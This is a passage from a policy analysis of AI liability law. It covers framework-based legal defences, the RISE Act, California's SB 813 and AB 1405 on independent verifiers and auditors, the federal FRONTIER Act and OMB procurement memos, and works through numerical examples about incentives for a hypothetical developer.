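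The legislature removed the general duty of reasonable care along with the defence, so developers no longer need protection from that duty.

### Ohio's data breach law

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect on 2 November 2018, is the main American precedent for using a framework as a defence against lawsuits by injured people. A company that has been hacked can raise the defence when customers sue over the theft of their personal information.

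Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company that wants to use the defence must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework. The legislature itself chose the list, which has six general entries, including NIST's cybersecurity framework, the Center for Internet Security's controls and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. Companies in regulated fields can qualify through the security rules of certain federal laws, such as the one on health information. A company that relies on the payment card industry's standard must also follow one of the general frameworks. When a framework is revised, companies have a year to conform to the new version. Texas and Colorado instead referred to the latest version.

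The programme must be designed to protect against anticipated threats, and its scale must suit the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of security tools. A company whose programme meets these conditions has an affirmative defence to any tort claim (a claim for a civil wrong such as negligence) alleging that its poor security led to the data breach. The defence doesn't cover contract claims.

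No agency approves the programme in advance. Blank Rome's *Ohio’s Data Protection Act* states that the company must show that it meets every requirement, and a court decides whether it has. That may be difficult, because many of the listed frameworks have no standard certification process, as Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* points out. To show that its programme reasonably conformed to NIST's framework, a company may need much the same evidence and experts that it would have needed to show that its security was reasonable.

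Larkfield could not use this defence against the hospital, because the hospital's complaint is about Larkfield's model, not how Larkfield stores personal data. But if the criminal had stolen patients' records and the patients sued the hospital, the hospital could use the defence against them.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes the Ohio Act as a model for later state laws. The Act is a less exact model for AI. The cybersecurity frameworks it lists include detailed controls, so an expert can often check whether a company had them in place on the day of the breach. NIST's AI framework mostly describes how an organisation should manage risk, so two developers could both follow it and release models with very different safeguards.

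### Immunity in return for disclosure

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill that would protect developers largely in return for publishing information. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, concerns AI products used by "learned professionals" such as doctors and lawyers when they serve clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors if it did three things:

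- published a model card (a document on the product's training data, evaluation, limits and safeguards) before deploying the product, and kept it up to date
- published the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety
- gave professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, ways of failing and appropriate uses.

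The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new, material way the product fails. If it missed the deadline, it would lose the immunity only where the missing update caused the harm. The bill would override state law on the claims it covers, but people could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

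The bill would not require the product to be safe. Its definition of an error includes false output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", so the immunity would cover ordinary carelessness. Its only private standard is for the model card, which must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". If every developer published vague model cards, a vague one might be enough. No agency would check the documents, and a court would look at them only after someone had been harmed.

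Senator Cynthia Lummis denies in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill creates "blanket immunity". She argues that developers would have to disclose how their products work, and that licensed professionals could then choose their tools sensibly and remain responsible for their advice. This argument has some merit, because a doctor knows the patient, has a duty to check the tool's advice and usually carries insurance. Many American courts already let drug makers meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, though that rule covers only warnings, and it applies to drugs that a regulator has approved.

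The argument is weakest when the professional does nothing wrong. Suppose a doctor uses a medical product made by Larkfield, which discloses in its model card that the product sometimes miscalculates doses for children. The product recommends too high a dose, and the doctor misses the mistake despite checking as carefully as most doctors would. The child's family can't win against the doctor, who took reasonable care, or against Larkfield, even if a careful developer would have fixed the fault before release. Disclosure would have helped the family only if it had led the doctor to avoid the product or catch the mistake.

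The bill has made little progress. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors and no action since its introduction. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* says the bill was still before the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its effective date, 1 December 2025, is already past.

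### When a defence is cheaper than safety

Suppose Larkfield expects a new model to cause $200 million in damage through break-ins, and sees a 30% chance that a court will hold it liable. Its expected liability is $60 million. A state then offers an affirmative defence to developers that follow a recognised framework. The defence cuts the chance of liability to 5% rather than zero, because Larkfield might still fail to prove that it followed the framework. Its expected liability falls to $10 million, so the defence is worth $50 million to Larkfield.

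Larkfield's engineers also propose better monitoring of how customers use the model. The framework doesn't require this monitoring, which would cost $20 million and prevent half the damage. Assume that following the framework costs $15 million and, for now, that it prevents no damage. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| Larkfield's choice | Spending | Expected payout | Total cost to Larkfield | Loss left with victims |
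|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 60 | 60 | 140 |
| Monitoring only | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Framework only | 15 | 10 | 25 | 190 |
| Both | 35 | 5 | 40 | 95 |

Without the defence, Larkfield would buy the monitoring, because spending $20 million would cut its expected payouts by $30 million. With the defence, monitoring would cut them by only $5 million. Even monitoring that prevented all the damage would save at most $10 million, so a company that cared only about liability would never spend $20 million on it. Larkfield therefore buys only the defence, and victims bear $190 million of losses instead of $70 million. Skipping the monitoring is plainly careless by Hand's test, since $20 million would have prevented $100 million of damage, but the defence stops the court from acting on that.

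Frameworks usually prevent some harm, which could change the result for victims. This framework would have to prevent about 26% of the damage to leave victims no worse off than if Larkfield had done nothing, and about 63% to leave them as well off as the monitoring would.

Whether Larkfield buys monitoring also depends on the framework's legal effect. Monitoring saves Larkfield $100 million multiplied by the chance of liability, so it is worth buying only if that chance stays above 20%. If the framework were merely evidence of reasonable care, or created a weak presumption, the hospital could point to the cheap monitoring that Larkfield had turned down, and the chance might well stay above 20%. It would be much less likely to do so if the framework gave Larkfield a full defence or an immunity.

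Real companies have other reasons to buy safety measures, including their reputation, customers and insurers. A company that rejects a safety measure to save money can also end up paying more if its defence fails. Fryc cites a 1994 case in which General Motors had followed industry standards but resisted safer designs for economic reasons, and that resistance counted against it on punitive damages.

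### Whether such defences are worth having

Supporters argue that a defence gives companies certainty. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer learns what reasonable care required only after somebody has been hurt and a jury has reviewed its decisions. A named framework lets it plan, which matters most to small companies that can't afford a long lawsuit. However, the statutes provide less certainty than this suggests. A Texas company can't be sure which frameworks count as recognised, and an Ohio company has to wait for a court to decide whether its programme conformed. A state could have private verifiers decide in advance, as in the defence that California's SB 813 once contained and in a liability proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball.

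The second argument is about incentives. Earlier laws mostly punished businesses that failed to protect data, and Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019) presents Ohio's approach as a voluntary alternative that rewards businesses for protecting data. This gives a company with poor security a reason to improve, and to get the reward it has to do so before anything goes wrong.

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, drew the opposite conclusion when he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The bill would have protected companies and local governments from liability for cybersecurity incidents if they met certain requirements (Florida Senate, *Cybersecurity Incident Liability*, 2024). In his veto letter, which Radey Law Firm (2024) reproduces in part, DeSantis objected that protecting those who only "substantially" complied with minimum standards "incentivizes doing the minimum", and that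 consumers might be left with "inadequate recourse". Phelps Dunbar's *No Data Breach Immunity in Florida After Governor Vetoes Bill* reports that he was still willing to consider another form of protection.

Both sides could be right about different companies. If most businesses do less than the minimum, a defence that brings them up to it could prevent many breaches, even if a few careful ones relax. That is plausible for Ohio, where the law covers every kind of business down to sole proprietors, but less so for frontier AI, which has few developers, the largest of which already publish safety frameworks. If those developers could qualify for the defence without changing what they do, it would reduce their liability without making anyone safer.

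The objection that injured people bear the losses from a weak standard applies to Ohio's law, to the RISE Act and to the bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would restrict product-liability suits. It doesn't apply to the Texas defence, which doesn't take away anyone's right to sue. Supporters of the broader defences can answer that many victims would lose or never sue anyway. In the example, even without the defence, victims bear $70 million of the $100 million in damage that remains after Larkfield buys the monitoring. But the defence raises their loss to $190 million, and they had no say in choosing the framework. A legislature could reduce the problem by denying the defence to a company that knew of a cheap and effective precaution and left it out. Courts would then have to examine the company's choices again, so the defence would provide less certainty.

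Ohio has had its law for eight years, but a limited search found only commentary on it and no data on whether companies improved their security because of it. A podcast episode on *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis from Cleveland State University's law school, left open whether the defence would persuade companies and whether the listed standards protect people well enough, according to Chartable. A researcher could compare breaches and security spending at Ohio companies with those at similar companies in states without such a law, before and after 2018. This would be difficult because insurers and large customers often demand the same frameworks, so a company may have adopted one for them.

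## Private verifiers designated by the state

A company that relies on a framework as a defence usually learns whether it qualifies only when a court rules, after the harm. Some legislatures have considered having a private body decide earlier. Under the independent verification organisation (IVO) model, the government states the outcome it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and designates private organisations to judge whether developers achieve it. Each developer chooses one of these organisations and normally pays it. A verified developer might receive a defence in lawsuits or permission to keep operating.

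Schemes differ in the size of the benefit and in whether verification is compulsory. California's SB 813 began as a voluntary scheme with a very large benefit, but the version that became law offers a very small one. A bill in Congress would make verification compulsory for the largest developers.

### Regulatory markets and Ball's bargain

The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that companies left to regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public. They propose that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways to meet goals the government sets.

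Suppose a government wants delivery robots to injure fewer than one person per million trips. One private regulator might inspect the robots' software, and another might track their movements and fine reckless operators. Robot companies could choose either regulator, and the government would renew a regulator's licence only if the companies that chose it met the target. Officials could judge this without understanding the software, as long as they counted injuries accurately.

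In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball kept the licensed private bodies but proposed making membership voluntary. A developer that agreed to meet a body's safety and security standards and accept its audits would be protected from tort liability when other people misused its models. If Larkfield had joined, the hospital would probably lose its case, because a criminal misused the model.

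Verifiers could compete for customers by lowering their standards. Ball's main safeguard against this is licensing. The government would license only bodies that were technically credible and independent of the industry, would review them periodically, and could revoke the licence of one that ignored its customers' violations. Those customers would then risk losing their protection, which gives them a reason to avoid careless verifiers. A developer that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would get no protection even with a certificate.

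These safeguards work only if the government can spot a careless verifier. That is harder for frontier AI than for delivery robots, where the government can count injuries, because frontier AI's worst harms may be very rare.

### SB 813 in 2025

State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and the non-profit Fathom sponsored it. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes it and often helps to draft it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", an earlier name for IVOs, for three years at a time. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing models and reducing dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The attorney general would judge the plan, the applicant's staff and the applicant's independence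 from the AI industry, but could not change the plan.

A certificate from one of these organisations would have created an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. The defendant would have had to show only that the model or application was certified when the claimant was injured. A company that uses Ohio's data breach defence, by contrast, has to prove that its security programme conformed to a framework. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so the defence would have protected even reckless companies. It would have covered accidents as well as misuse. In both respects it went further than Ball's proposal.

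The committee called this near total immunity, and noted that it would protect not only the developer but also companies that used a certified product. In one of its examples, a company puts self-driving cars that run certified software on the road despite noticing serious safety problems, and one of the cars kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not win a lawsuit against the company or the developer. The committee added that a company using certified software would have a reason not to look for dangers, since its intent would be harder to prove if it didn't know about them.

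The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, argued that companies with meaningful certificates did not need the defence, because courts can already consider whether a company followed industry standards when deciding if it took reasonable care. The group also argued that the defence would be harmful if the private standards were bad, because a weak certificate could then take away an injured person's rights.

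This is a strong argument against making a certificate decisive, but it leaves out the certainty that a legal defence can give developers. The value of that certainty depends on how demanding the standard is, which the bill left mostly to the private organisations' plans.

The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, though for different reasons. It doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to choose verifiers, and it complained that the bill did not define terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm". It also objected to the exclusion of industry from the verifying organisations. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to use established standards bodies such as ISO instead of creating new ones.

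A coalition of three advocacy groups found weaknesses in the attorney general's powers. The bill appeared to require at least one designation even if no applicant was good enough. A developer could also keep its defence while the attorney general was removing its verifier. The committee worried that the bill provided little oversight of the verifiers, which would audit their own independence from industry and report the results.

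McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. A claimant could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Like other presumptions of reasonable care, this would have changed the hospital's legal position little. It also protected only developers, so it would not have helped the company that ran the self-driving cars.

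### What California enacted in 2026

The presumption disappeared when McNerney rewrote the bill around a new state commission, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. As of June 2026, the commission was to write two kinds of standard: a minimum for complying with state law, and an "advanced" standard for systems that went substantially beyond the minimum. IVOs would assess systems against the advanced standard. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to cover health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The Chamber also asked whether the standards would be advisory or become binding in practice.

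The legislature then dropped the commission and its duty to write safety standards. The Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

| Version of SB 813 | Who designates verifiers | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Affirmative defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption of due care for developers |
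| June 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a commission's criteria | No defence or presumption |
| Signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set application requirements, publish its criteria for designating IVOs and write procedures for removing them. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant:

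- can assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify suitable metrics and methods
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- is independent of the companies it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on them.

The agency only has to consider these points, so it seems to have some freedom in how it weighs them. The Act doesn't set a date for the first designation or require the agency to designate anyone. This corrects the problem the coalition found in the 2025 bill, but it also means California could reach 2028 with criteria but no verifiers.

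An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but it can't agree to terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the results. Larkfield therefore can't offer a bonus for a favourable assessment. It can still hire a different verifier the next year if the assessment is unfavourable, which gives a verifier that wants to keep its customers a reason to be lenient.

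The procedures for suspending or ending a designation must consider six matters:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

In the 2025 version, the attorney general could also revoke a designation if a certified model caused significant harm. The final list doesn't mention harm. The agency could perhaps treat a serious accident as evidence of incompetence, but it would have to connect the accident to the verifier's work. The change is fairer to verifiers, since even a careful one will sometimes miss a fault. It also moves the law away from Hadfield and Clark's idea of judging private regulators by their results.

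Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding. The first report is due no sooner than a year after designation. The reports don't have to include the results of individual assessments, so a legislator could compare two IVOs' methods but not how often each finds a problem.

The agency must also state prominently on its website that publishing these criteria is not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system or model. A developer could still advertise that a state-designated organisation had assessed its model, and many customers would probably take this as approval.

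### The clause on lawsuits

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could do without SB 813. The clause may help Larkfield slightly, because a judge could not easily exclude the audit as irrelevant.

An audit can also help the hospital. If the auditor had warned Larkfield that criminals could use its model to break into hospital computers, and Larkfield had released the model unchanged, the audit would be strong evidence of carelessness. A developer might therefore ask its auditors to look less closely, or not have an audit at all. The Act allows the second choice, since it doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. It also prevents anyone from being held liable solely for failing to meet a standard under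 the Act.

The clause leaves some questions for the courts. It refers to an audit that has been performed, but doesn't require that the system passed or that the auditor was an IVO. It is also unclear which standards count as "identified". The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, and working groups must help identify standards, but the agency no longer has to publish a safety standard for AI systems.

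A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the Act as a voluntary, flexible framework that takes effect on 1 January. The framework is voluntary, but the release overstates its effect by crediting the Act with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations". A developer can ignore the scheme and lose only a piece of evidence it might have used in court.

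### The register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, at the same time. It regulates "covered" audits, which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 53 requires Larkfield to follow its published framework, and an audit of whether it does so would probably count. The Government Operations Agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering.

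AB 1405 sets the conditions for anyone who audits compliance with state law, while SB 813 lets the state recognise auditors with particular expertise in assessing risk as IVOs. An auditing firm could register under AB 1405 without becoming an IVO, but an IVO that also audited compliance would have to register. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The Assembly committee noted in July 2026 that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, despite several attempts, and suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could conduct them.

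To register, an auditor must submit its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. The law doesn't require the agency to test the auditor's competence first. Once registered, the auditor has to follow rules on independence:

- It can't audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count by itself.
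- It can't audit its own work, such as a control system that it designed for the company.
- It can't assign anyone who had a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.
- Its staff can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.

The last rule was stricter in an earlier version of AB 1405, which banned auditors from accepting a job with the company until 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, they could start the following week. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions the job until the audit is over.

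The auditor must give the company a report that describes the audit's results, any deficiencies and any evidence the auditor could not obtain. The law doesn't require anyone to send the state a copy. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards, a small example of deemed compliance.

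OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California laws, according to MLex (2026), though they would prefer federal standards. BSA, a software trade association, argued that California was acting before standards for AI audits were ready and was adding to fragmentation.

### Connecticut and Virginia

Other states have been more tentative. Connecticut's HB 5222 is a pilot for independent verification, and Virginia has a law to study it. MLex describes the two states' efforts as working groups and pilot programmes for evaluating audits and verification. A study can recommend, but not create, a defence for verified developers. A pilot can test how verifiers work, but it changes how courts treat their findings only if the statute gives those findings legal effect.

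The same term can describe very different laws. California used "independent verification organization" in a statute that makes an audit ordinary evidence, while the statute's predecessor would have let a certificate defeat nearly every injury claim. An audit in Connecticut or Virginia would normally be ordinary evidence too, unless the state legislates otherwise.

### The federal draft and its successor

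On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have IVOs audit them twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The IVOs would check whether a developer complied with the law and whether its safety framework was adequate. CAISI would license the IVOs, set rules on their conflicts of interest, receive their findings and discipline those that broke the rules.

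The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use the models. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and introduced the part on frontier safety as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates two jobs that the draft had given to independent verification organizations (IVOs). A "large" frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it follows its own framework. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. A new Under Secretary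 of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs.

If Larkfield were very large, the process would work roughly like this:

1. Larkfield hires an IVO and gives it access to unredacted documents, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time.
3. Larkfield has 14 days to tell the IVO how it is responding to the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate.
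4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield sends the IVO's opinion and the main findings to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model. For less urgent problems, the bill leaves regulations to specify when a developer must take corrective action. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

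The IVO would have to judge whether Larkfield's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Unlike California's attorney general under SB 53, it could therefore readily object to the weak threshold in the earlier example, which holds back only a model that can disable a country's power grid. The hospital break-in might still fall outside the IVO's work, because the bill defines catastrophe with the same figures as SB 53.

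Larkfield would be allowed to operate without facing penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the bill's section on verification would give it no defence against lawsuits by injured people. The section would, however, make the IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The claimant would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the relevant federal guidance could not be found guilty of wilful misconduct.

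Without the immunity, a small verifier might refuse to assess the most dangerous models because one mistake could bankrupt it. But the immunity also removes a financial reason for verifiers to be careful, so the state has to rely mainly on the licence to ensure that they are.

According to MLex, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on frontier developers for transparency, third-party audits or incident reports. Those laws probably include the audit requirement that Illinois enacted in July. In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had not advanced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte said that month he hoped for a hearing in November. He also said the parts of the original package could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

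### The argument for competing verifiers

Supporters want several verifiers to compete instead of having one agency test every model. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. The government can define the outcome it wants without knowing how to achieve it.
2. Private organisations can judge whether developers achieve that outcome, and do so better than an agency.
3. Competition leads them to improve their methods.
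4. The government can identify bad verifiers and remove them before they do much harm.

Verifiers need to be able to measure the outcome the government sets. The FRONTIER Act defines an acceptable level of risk reduction as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Two honest verifiers could disagree about how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon and about the value of the medicines it might help discover. The definition also lets a developer justify a greater risk by predicting greater benefits. How many deaths to risk for a medical advance is a political judgement, and the bill leaves much of it to private verifiers.

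The argument that private organisations have more expertise than the government is stronger. They can usually pay more and hire faster than an agency, and they can change their tests when models change. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of putting detailed technical standards into law. But there are few organisations to license. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the existing system for auditing AI "virtually non-existent". They were opposing AB 1405, so they had a reason to stress this, but Fathom had also estimated that only a handful of organisations could qualify under SB 813.

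Competition improves a service when customers want it to be good and can tell whether it is. Developers want verifiers to be quick, cheap and discreet. Some also want accurate results, so they can find dangerous faults before release. But the people the model might harm need accurate results most, and they don't choose the verifier. The Senate committee objected to SB 813 on these grounds in 2025, saying that verifiers competing for business would have an incentive to lower their standards.

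The argument therefore depends heavily on the government's ability to remove bad verifiers. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, says that verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". This works well for frequent harms, such as fraud by chatbots, which officials can count. It works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a strict verifier's customers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a lenient verifier's customers have a 2% chance. If each verifier has five customers and all the risks are independent, the chance that a verifier gets through five years without a catastrophe is:

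- strict verifier: 0.99²⁵, or about 78%
- lenient verifier: 0.98²⁵, or about 60%.

The lenient verifier doubles the danger but will probably still have a clean record after five years. Officials who waited for a catastrophe would usually learn nothing in that time, and anything they did learn would come too late. To find out sooner, they would have to examine the verifiers' work directly or watch for smaller incidents, and both require some of the expertise that the government hoped to get from outside.

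To address this, the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk reduction, even if no disaster has followed. The IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO therefore has good reason to put its doubts in writing. It might also list every weakness it can think of to protect itself, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

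### A strict verifier and a lenient one

Suppose Larkfield can choose between two verifiers whose certificates carry the same legal benefit, worth $100 million to the company. The stricter one would require better safeguards, and building them would delay Larkfield by two months.

| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 3 | 2 |
| Extra safeguards | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of delay | 40 | 0 |
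| Value of the certificate | 100 | 100 |
| Net gain to Larkfield | 37 | 93 |

Larkfield gains $56 million by choosing the lenient verifier. California's ban on payments that depend on results would not change this, since neither verifier's fee depends on what it finds. If other developers make the same calculation, the strict verifier will have to relax its requirements or go out of business.

Ball's safeguard gives Larkfield a reason to choose the strict verifier, because Larkfield could lose its protection if the government revoked the lenient verifier's licence. If it would then lose the full $100 million, and the strict verifier's licence were safe, Larkfield would choose the strict verifier only if it thought the chance of revocation was above 56%. If the certificate were worth $200 million, the threshold would fall to 28%. A larger benefit thus makes the safeguard stronger, as long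 as the government is willing to use it.

However, a larger benefit also makes revocation more disruptive. If three of the biggest developers used the same verifier, revoking its designation would expose all three to lawsuits at once or, under a compulsory scheme, force them to find a new verifier quickly. Officials might well give the verifier another warning instead. Developers would notice this and come to think revocation less likely.

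If the benefit of a certificate is too small, developers may not seek one. Larkfield would not pay even the lenient verifier's $7 million cost for a certificate worth only $5 million. The signed version of SB 813 may offer too little benefit, although verification could still help a developer win customers or get cheaper insurance. Congress could avoid this problem by making verification compulsory, but Larkfield would still have a $56 million incentive to choose the lenient verifier.

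The strict verifier's certificate could be worth more to Larkfield than the lenient one's. Under SB 813 as signed, a jury can give more weight to a demanding audit than to a superficial one, whereas the 2025 version would have given both the same power to defeat a claim. Customers and insurers can also prefer a verifier with a reputation for strictness. Larkfield would choose the strict verifier if its certificate were worth at least $56 million more. A gap that large seems unlikely unless outsiders can see how the verifiers differ, and they would learn little about this from California's annual reports.

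Another solution is to stop developers from choosing or paying their own verifier. In a policy framework published in June 2026, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. An agency could also assign verifiers at random, and researchers have tested such arrangements outside AI. Under random assignment, verifiers would gain no customers by being lenient. They would also have less reason to compete on speed or price, which is part of what supporters of the market wanted from it.

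### Fathom's two roles

Fathom sponsored SB 813 in 2025 and was still its sponsor when the Assembly committee considered the bill in July 2026. In 2025 it told the Senate committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to have the expertise to become verifiers. The advocacy groups that opposed the bill wondered whether any organisation in the United States could qualify "other than perhaps the sponsor".

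The concern was reasonable given the text at the time. The attorney general had to designate at least one organisation, could not change that organisation's plan and would rely on the organisation's own audit of its independence. If Fathom had been the only successful applicant, it could have sold developers a nearly complete defence against injury claims under a scheme it had promoted.

Nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that Fathom would have been a lenient verifier, and an organisation that has spent years thinking about verification might be good at it. The signed Act also makes being a designated verifier much less valuable, because an IVO's work is now only evidence and the state doesn't have to designate anyone. But the Act's conflict-of-interest criteria mostly cover a verifier's ties to the companies it assesses. They don't expressly address an applicant that promoted the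 law and would benefit from strict entry requirements that keep out competitors.

Fathom now describes itself as an independent non-profit that developed and championed the verification model and works with policymakers across the country. In its statement on the FRONTIER Act, it doesn't mention any plan to apply for a licence. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) exist, what prevents others from entering the market and how independent they are of the AI industry.

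## Frameworks and certificates as conditions for selling to government

Governments can also reward a certificate or safety framework through what they buy, and they rarely need a new statute to do it. An agency buying a chatbot for its staff, for example, can make either one a condition of eligibility, award points for it when scoring bids, or require it in the contract.

When a framework or certificate is a condition of eligibility, the agency rejects any bid that lacks it, however good the rest of the bid is. The contracting officer, who runs the purchase and signs for the government, enforces the condition. A losing bidder can challenge the award if the winner didn't meet it. If the winner's certificate lapses after the award, the agency can do little unless the contract also requires the company to keep it.

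If a framework or certificate only earns points, a bidder without one can still win. Officials score the bids using the weights the agency announced, and they may have no evidence of what a bidder's framework achieves beyond the bidder's own claims. A vendor that abandons the framework after winning breaks no obligation to the agency unless the contract includes it.

A contract term binds the vendor for as long as the contract runs. If the vendor breaks it, the contracting officer can demand a correction, stop using the product or end the contract, which is called termination for default. Outsiders normally can't enforce the term. If Larkfield promised a public health agency that it would monitor its model for misuse, the hospital that suffered the break-in could not sue over that promise, but it could cite the promise as evidence in its negligence case.

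### The documents US agencies must request

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, tells agencies to test AI products "to the greatest extent practicable" before they choose one. The contract must let the agency check the product's performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter. In an independent evaluation, the agency must use test data it has defined itself. The vendor should not have access to this data, which makes it harder to prepare a product for the test.

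As a large exception, the agency may let the vendor do this later testing if it watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". An agency with no AI specialists and a tight deadline could say that very little was practicable and end up relying on the vendor's own figures.

The tests also concern the agency's particular task. Officials buying a tool to sort benefit claims would test how accurately it sorts them, and would have little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. M-25-22 adds duties for "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about housing or credit. For these uses, agencies should get enough information from vendors to complete an impact assessment. The memo doesn't cover national security systems or common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors.

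OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, followed in December. It carries out President Trump's order on "woke AI" and applies to the large language models (LLMs, the kind behind chatbots) that agencies buy, again leaving out national security systems. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and an agency must get enough information from the vendor to judge whether they are. It has to request at least:

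- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer states what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model card, or a similar card for the system or its data
- tutorials, developer guides or similar help for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

An agency that wants more information can ask for bias test results, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, or details of any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

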